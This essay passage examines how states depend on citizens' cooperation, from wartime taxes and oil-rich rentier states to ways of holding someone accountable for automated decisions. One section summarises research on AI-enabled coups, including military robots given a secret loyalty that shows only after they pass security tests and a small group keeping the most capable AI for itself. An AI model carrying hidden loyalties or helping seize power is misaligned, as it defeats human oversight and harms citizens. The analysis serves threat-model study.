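Between 1915 and 1918, the United States entered the First World War, drafted millions of men and raised the top rate of federal income tax from 7 to 77 per cent. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that such increases were partly a response to demands for fairness. Those making these demands argued that if the state conscripted the labour of ordinary men, it should also conscript the wealth of the rich.

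Good Authority, a political science site, reports that the two political scientists' work on inheritance taxes covered 19 countries over two centuries, and that mass warfare did more than electoral democracy to bring about progressive taxation. According to EuropeNow's review of their book *Taxing the Rich*, supporters of high taxes on the rich were on the defensive once memories of the wars faded.

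A government short of money for a war might tax the rich whether or not anyone thinks it fair, but the rich can resist. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2021) studied up to 18 countries from the late nineteenth century onwards and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only when elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

The history fits contingent consent, because people asked to risk their lives demanded that others carry part of the burden. But in Scheve and Stasavage's explanation, the fairness argument persuaded political majorities, which could have happened without soldiers threatening to stop fighting. Australia shows the threat of refusal more directly. Its voters rejected conscription for overseas service in 1916 and 1917, and the government had to keep relying on volunteers.

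According to a description of *Taxing the Rich* published by the campaign group Canadians for Tax Fairness, technology now allows wars with fewer soldiers, so arguments about unequal sacrifice no longer persuade people to tax the rich. If machines did all the fighting, there would be no veterans to make those arguments.

### How AI could replace cooperation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to almost everything a state does. It argues that governments serve people's interests partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because governments can't function without people. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI took over the work, that reason would weaken.

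| What governments need | How AI could supply it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | AI does most of the work, and taxes on its profits replace taxes on wages | A forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century |
| Force | Autonomous weapons and surveillance replace soldiers and police | Partly observed. Drones have replaced some pilots, but every army still depends on people |
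| Administration | Software replaces officials, who can question or bend an instruction | Partly observed. Robodebt removed compliance officers from most cases |
| Consent to all of this | Leaders lose less by ignoring citizens or reducing their rights | A forecast |

In the tax example, suppose that taxes on AI companies bring in another £9 billion. Losing taxpayers' trust would still cost £225 million, but that would now be only 2.25 per cent of revenue. The finance minister would have much less reason to care what taxpayers think, even though she is no worse a person than before.

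Kulveit and colleagues think governments could stop needing their citizens' cooperation without anyone planning it. A country that kept human soldiers and officials might fall behind rivals that automated, and software is cheaper than staff. Leaders may also like a workforce that, if they can control it, takes no bribes and has no convictions. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Police with good enough surveillance could stop protests before they grew.

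Public opinion may not stop governments from replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons, since surveys suggest that support for these weapons depends heavily on how often they make mistakes. The machines might not always obey, since some AI models refused to help a fictional chief executive hide a crime. A government might remove that reluctance by training its own models.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well since Kulveit and colleagues wrote. The scenarios' political assumptions are weaker. A government with AI capable of replacing its army could still keep human soldiers, because voters insist on it or because its leaders don't trust whoever controls the machines.

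Someone could also deliberately remove the need for cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. People who attempt coups have always needed others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

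Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove the need for accomplices in a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty to themselves, which military robots would reveal only after passing their security tests and entering service. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer systems. The need for accomplices is well established, but nobody has yet carried out a coup using AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of influence that nobody may intend, whereas a coup would require a plotter but could be over in days.

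### What happened in states with oil

Some governments already need little tax from their citizens because they can sell oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a precedent. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, taking account of income, region and other influences. He estimated that depending on oil exports as much as Kuwait or Nigeria did lowered a country's score on a ten-point democracy scale by 1.5 points.

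Ross found some evidence that taxes explain part of oil's effect on democracy. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and allowing for those taxes reduced the estimated effect by 17 per cent. Oil states also spent more on their armed forces, though they didn't have significantly more soldiers. But one specialist he cites saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand democracy, even when it provoked revolts.

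Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the whole finding that oil hinders democracy. Oil states differ from other states in many ways, and some might have been authoritarian without oil. To remove the influence of permanent differences between countries, they used statistical models that track changes within each country, with records going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil and minerals to hinder democracy. Ross had reported in a footnote that his own oil result lost significance in a test of this kind.

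Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries were irrelevant. Only four countries produced significant amounts of oil per person as late as 1949, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found no strong effect before those takeovers but a large one after about 1980, when countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

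The reply is persuasive because it fits the proposed cause. Oil frees a government from depending on its taxpayers only once the government gets the money. The same would apply to AI. If AI companies keep most of their profits, or earn them in another country, a government may still depend on ordinary taxpayers, or it may come to depend on the companies.

A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, and protests for democracy increased. Other events could have coincided with the peaks, but Levi's theory would predict this pattern if rulers who lose their oil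 money have to rely on their citizens again.

Prichard and co-authors retested the theory with better revenue data and found support for it, while Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, report that results vary by region and that there is substantial evidence against it. On balance, oil money since about 1980 has probably helped authoritarian rulers stay in power. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships, the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues' readers in rich countries have most reason to fear. Ross himself noted that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

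Oil is also an incomplete test because it replaces taxpayers but not soldiers, police or clerks. Even the richest oil state needs many people to obey orders. AI could replace all of them, which might make its effect larger. These studies also measured democracy, not legitimacy. Even without democracy, a monarch who charges no income tax and hands out well-paid government jobs may be very popular.

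### Who could still impose a cost

Norway's experience suggests that a government can have plenty of oil money and still answer to voters and courts. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) tested this idea in about 950 Brazilian municipalities. Some received large payments from offshore oil under a fixed formula, and local politicians could not influence the amount. The money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. There, incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. Masi and colleagues (2024) similarly found that natural resource income weakened countries' ability to raise taxes, but not where institutions constrained the executive.

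This is good evidence that strong institutions can restrain a government that has easy money. It's weaker evidence about a government that no longer needs people, because institutions rely on people to enforce their decisions. If a president loses an election and won't leave, officials and army officers have to decide whom to obey. In Norway, people still hold those jobs. If machines did them, the election result would matter only if the machines, or the people who controlled them, followed it.

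Kulveit and colleagues also warn that one safeguard can weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the profits from AI to pay everyone an income. The payments keep people from starving, but citizens who once financed the government now depend on it, and it could threaten to stop paying them.

Rival elites could still make rulers face consequences for their decisions. A president would need the companies that build and run the AI, and those companies could demand something in return. Generals, regional governors and foreign governments might also resist. But they would all bargain mainly for themselves. The wealthy elites Dorr and Shin describe used their power to limit what wartime governments could take from them, and so avoided sharing a burden with conscripts.

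### Legitimacy that a government doesn't need

Governments already respect many people whose labour they don't need. Retired people rarely fight and often pay little income tax, but democracies give them pensions and medical care, partly because they vote and partly because younger people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Many politicians also believe that citizens have rights whether or not they are useful. Such beliefs could long outlast the conditions that helped create them. But retired people have always lived alongside workers whom the government needed, so their treatment can't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

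People could still see a government as legitimate after it stopped needing their cooperation. Tyler's research suggests that people care about being heard and treated with respect, and such a government could still offer both. If AI also improved public services, people might feel more obliged to obey than they do now, but they would have less protection if the government later stopped treating them well.

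Whether the government would keep its normative legitimacy depends on the theory. A government that served people well could still pass Raz's test. Locke's followers have more reason to worry, because consent means less when refusing would make no difference.

Citizens' views of their government would also become harder to discover. Levi can learn something about how French-speaking Canadians viewed their government because it asked them to fight and they stayed at home. A government that needs no volunteers and little income tax gives people few chances to refuse, so widespread compliance could mean that people accept its authority or only that it asks little of them.

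## Ways to attach a cost to delegated decisions

A government that no longer needs its citizens' cooperation won't suffer much if they withhold it, but the law can still hold someone responsible for bad decisions. It could require a named official to answer for each automated decision, or give senior managers personal duties. It could also make the users of AI pay for the harm it does, or require a deposit that they lose if their system fails. Companies sometimes make sacrifices voluntarily, as the AI company Anthropic did in November 2026 when it put off training its next model.

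### A name on every decision

The easiest proposal to implement is to put an official's name on each decision that software makes. French law already requires administrative decisions to carry their author's name and position, even when an agency sends them unsigned through an online service.

An official who signs decisions would face consequences only after an appeal or audit exposed a mistake, and usually to her reputation or career rather than her finances. A woman refused a disability benefit would at least know whom to ask. But a signature is uninformative when the signer's care makes no difference to the result, as when an official has 200 files a day to approve. She would approve 50,000 files in a year of 250 working days. If 2 per cent were wrong, she would have signed 1,000 wrong decisions, too many for an employer to sensibly discipline her for each one.

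It would make more sense to name the person who chose the score below which the office refuses claims, or the person who can switch the software off. The penalty could then depend on what that person controls, such as whether they tested the system first and how quickly they acted when claimants began to win appeals. Since 2024, Australia has required government agencies to appoint officials accountable for the agency's use of AI, which is closer to this idea than putting a name on every letter.

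An agency can evade the rule by naming someone junior, or by moving people to new jobs before the errors are discovered. Investigations can take many years, as Robodebt's did, so the duty would have little effect unless it continued after officials left their jobs.

### Senior managers in British finance

Britain has tried making senior bankers personally accountable for the areas they manage. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to show which executives had been responsible for what. Since March 2016, each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities, and by the end of 2019 the regime covered most other financial firms. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but it must prove that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had originally put the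 burden of proof on managers, but the government dropped this requirement before it took effect.

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not properly checking that the supplier was ready. A manager who buys an AI system could face the same duty, and the regulator could judge whether the manager had tested it without knowing how the model reached its answers.

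The bank's fine was nearly 600 times the manager's, but the manager had to pay his himself. British rules forbid financial firms to pay their managers' regulatory fines or insure managers against them, though firms can cover legal costs. This prevents the situation of many company directors, who are liable for sums they will never pay. But a firm can still offer a higher salary in advance to anyone who takes a risky post.

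It is harder to say whether the regime has improved decisions. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on behaviour. But firms have an incentive to tell their regulator this, and the review had no comparison group. The evidence from nineteenth-century American banks is better, but those bankers stood to lose far more than managers do under the British regime. Managers may respond to the regime by supervising their suppliers more closely, or just by collecting paperwork to suggest that they have. In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden.

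The public probably learns very little from the regime. The statements of responsibilities go to the regulators, so a customer can't look up who would answer for a failure like TSB's.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, whoever uses an AI system pays for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. Suppose a lender's software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and each error costs a customer £2,000. Customers lose £2 million a year, while the lender saves £1.5 million in staff costs. If the lender took reasonable care, it would owe nothing under a fault-based law, so it would keep using the software even though the harm exceeds the savings. Under strict liability, it would lose £500,000 a year and have good reason to stop.

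In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a €2 million cap on compensation for death or injury. The European Commission preferred two weaker measures, one of which has since been dropped.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Victims would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

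The revised Product Liability Directive became EU law in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the manufacturer must pay for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. A court can presume the defect or its role in the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

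The directive will do little for someone whose benefit claim an AI system wrongly refuses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It also places liability mainly on manufacturers, so the office that chose the software and set the threshold for refusals would usually not be liable under it.

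Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and doesn't think that obeying AI regulations should protect them from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei on this and agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. Amodei's standard is still based on fault, so the careful lender in the example would pay nothing.

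Compulsory insurance mainly ensures that victims get their money. Under Britain's law on self-driving cars, the insurer pays the injured person first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. A published premium could also give the public an estimate of a system's risk from a company that loses money if it guesses too low. But insurers need a record of past losses to set premiums well, and AI has a short one. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

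A company can evade liability by running its AI through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, which is a good argument for making insurance compulsory. Public agencies have no need to do this, since taxpayers would pay both their damages and their premiums.

### Money that a failure forfeits

Damages often arrive late or not at all, as the creditors of failed American banks found in the 1870s. A deposit avoids this problem because a third party already holds the money. For example, a software contractor could leave £10 million with an independent body for five years and lose part of it each time an audit found too many errors. If the contractor passed every audit, it would get the whole deposit back and lose only the interest it could have earned, about £2 million at 4 per cent a year.

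Before they open a surface mine, American coal companies have to provide a similar guarantee to cover the cost of restoring the land if they fail to do so. Some states let the largest companies simply promise to pay. Three of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with such promises outstanding.

Deposits can also come from individuals. British banks hold back part of their senior executives' bonuses for several years and can cancel that part if problems emerge. In 2025 regulators cut the longest holding period from eight years to four. Four years can be too short. An official who posted a four-year deposit when Cabinet approved Robodebt would have got it back months before the government stopped using averaged income to raise debts.

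Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a far bigger deposit. The United States would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A deposit gives a government a material reason to keep its word even if its voters don't care about promises to foreigners. But Patell and Guest warn that the gains from breaking such a promise might exceed any deposit. Similarly, a £10 million deposit won't much deter a contractor who can make £50 million by cutting corners.

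The body that holds the deposit must measure the errors itself, because a contractor that could lose it has a reason to hide them. If a public agency posts the deposit, forfeiting it only moves public money from one budget to another.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A deposit is one of the four kinds of costly signal that Quek distinguished in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). They differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four to AI.

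| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example for an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | It builds an expensive facility for testing its models |
| Installment | Later | No | It commits itself to years of outside checks on its models |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | It publicly promises to test every model before release |
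| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | It posts a deposit |

Imbrie and colleagues give a less direct example of a reducible cost, which is spending on AI models whose workings people can understand. The company pays at the start and may recover some of the money later.

Patell and Guest explain that an insincere sender can copy sunk and installment costs because these costs are the same whether or not the sender later keeps its word, so they don't make betrayal less attractive. Their argument concerns states that might gain overwhelming power, but it applies to companies too. If building a testing facility would keep regulators away for ten years, a company that cares only about profit may be as willing to build one as a company that cares about safety.

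Tied hands and reducible costs do penalise betrayal. A public promise works only if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it and will respond, for example by taking their business elsewhere. A promise to test models "appropriately" is too vague for outsiders to tell whether it has been broken. Patell and Guest also point out that intentions can change, because new people take charge or the old ones change their minds. A promise that was sincere when made may therefore not be kept once it becomes expensive.

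Quek tested how people react to the four kinds in experiments with 1,707 Americans. Participants read that one country had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it clearly more believable. For reducible costs, even a cost of 2 made the threat more believable.

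This result suggests that small gestures are mostly wasted unless they work like a deposit. But the participants knew exactly what each signal cost, and outsiders almost never know that about an AI company's signals. The participants were also judging a threat rather than a promise to be careful.

### What Anthropic's delay cost

*Decoding Intentions* used Anthropic as an example of a company sending a costly signal. Anthropic had an early version of its Claude chatbot in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but didn't release Claude until March 2023. Imbrie and colleagues counted the lost revenue as an installment cost. NDTV reports that Amodei later said the company had wanted to avoid starting an arms race and had lost its market lead by waiting.

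Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive said that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as people intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

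The weeks of delay that had already passed were a sunk cost, and the remaining weeks were an installment cost. Publicly promising to wait longer if necessary also ties the company's hands a little.

Outsiders can't calculate the total cost. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, the delay could use up half of that lead. But Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers can still use the current models, so the company keeps its existing income. It can also use its researchers and computers for other work. Staffing changes may set the company back for longer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional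 employees from the teams that build its models to work such as alignment and security.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and the shares opened about 7 per cent higher after the announcement. If a delay raises the share price, a company that cares only about its share price has a reason to announce one too, so a delay no longer shows which companies care about safety. But one morning's trading can't establish that the delay raised the price. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, which may have affected it. The company also couldn't have been sure beforehand how investors would react.

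The delay may also do little to slow dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The same forecasters think that if the company kept this up as AI progress accelerated, it would have a larger effect than the six-week delay and would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

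The estimate of two to three days measures the delay's benefit to the public, not what Anthropic gave up, and a signal can be informative without being useful, as education is in Spence's model. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of a model that is harder to steal or better aligned, which was the delay's stated purpose. But if Anthropic's research continued almost as before, the company probably gave up much less than six weeks of progress.

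An observer also needs to know that the delay was real. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it implies. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the pause was just a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Outside evaluators could also check the training schedule, since Anthropic has given them permanent access to the company (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026).

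If the delay was real, it is some evidence that Anthropic will risk part of its lead for safety, or for a reputation for safety, but weak evidence that it would accept a much larger loss. In September, the political scientist David Karpf pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei's concerns had not led him to delay the sale of shares. Extending the delay beyond January would be stronger evidence, because the company would probably give up more and win less praise with each further week.

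### The paid scapegoat

The main objection to attaching a cost to a person is that an institution can hire someone to bear it. A German press law of 1874 required every issue of a newspaper to name a responsible editor. Some papers that expected prosecution employed a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", who went to prison when necessary while the real editors kept working.

A benefits office could do much the same by paying an official an extra £30,000 a year to put his name on its software's decisions and resign if there was a scandal. Seeing him punished might satisfy the public, since people in the delegation experiments punished whoever visibly made the choice. The office would then seem legitimate again without having earned it, because its software would still make the same mistakes. The resignation might even make things worse by ending the pressure to fix them.

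The British regime for senior managers partly avoids scapegoating by penalising people for failing to do something within their power. A scapegoat with no power over the software would have no reasonable steps to take, so the regulator would have to look for someone who had that power. But this depends on the regulator being able to find out who was actually in charge.

The alternative is to rely on appeals, audits and independent review, which can improve decisions without making anyone suffer. Auditing a sample can take little staff time. Suppose again that an office makes 50,000 decisions a year, that 2 per cent are wrong, and that a proper check takes half an hour. Checking every file would take 25,000 hours, or about 13 full-time officials. Checking a random 1,000 would take 500 hours and would usually give an estimated error rate between about 1.1 and 2.9 per cent. That is accurate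 enough to show that a system is much worse than its supplier promised, though the audit would miss most individual mistakes.

Appeals can correct mistaken decisions, but often only for the people who appeal, as happened with Robodebt. If an agency had to reopen every similar case after losing an appeal, ignoring the tribunal would be much more expensive.

Independent review can also raise perceived legitimacy, as allied approval did for drone strikes, even though the reviewers risk nothing themselves. But Karpf doubts that outside monitoring achieves much without penalties. He argues that Amodei's comparison of Anthropic's evaluators to banking supervisors fails because the supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

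The penalty can fall on an organization instead of an individual. A reviewer with the power to suspend a system could deprive an agency of expected savings, or a company of revenue, until the errors were fixed. Officials would still have some reason to hide problems, as they did with Robodebt, but less than if admitting a mistake could end their careers.
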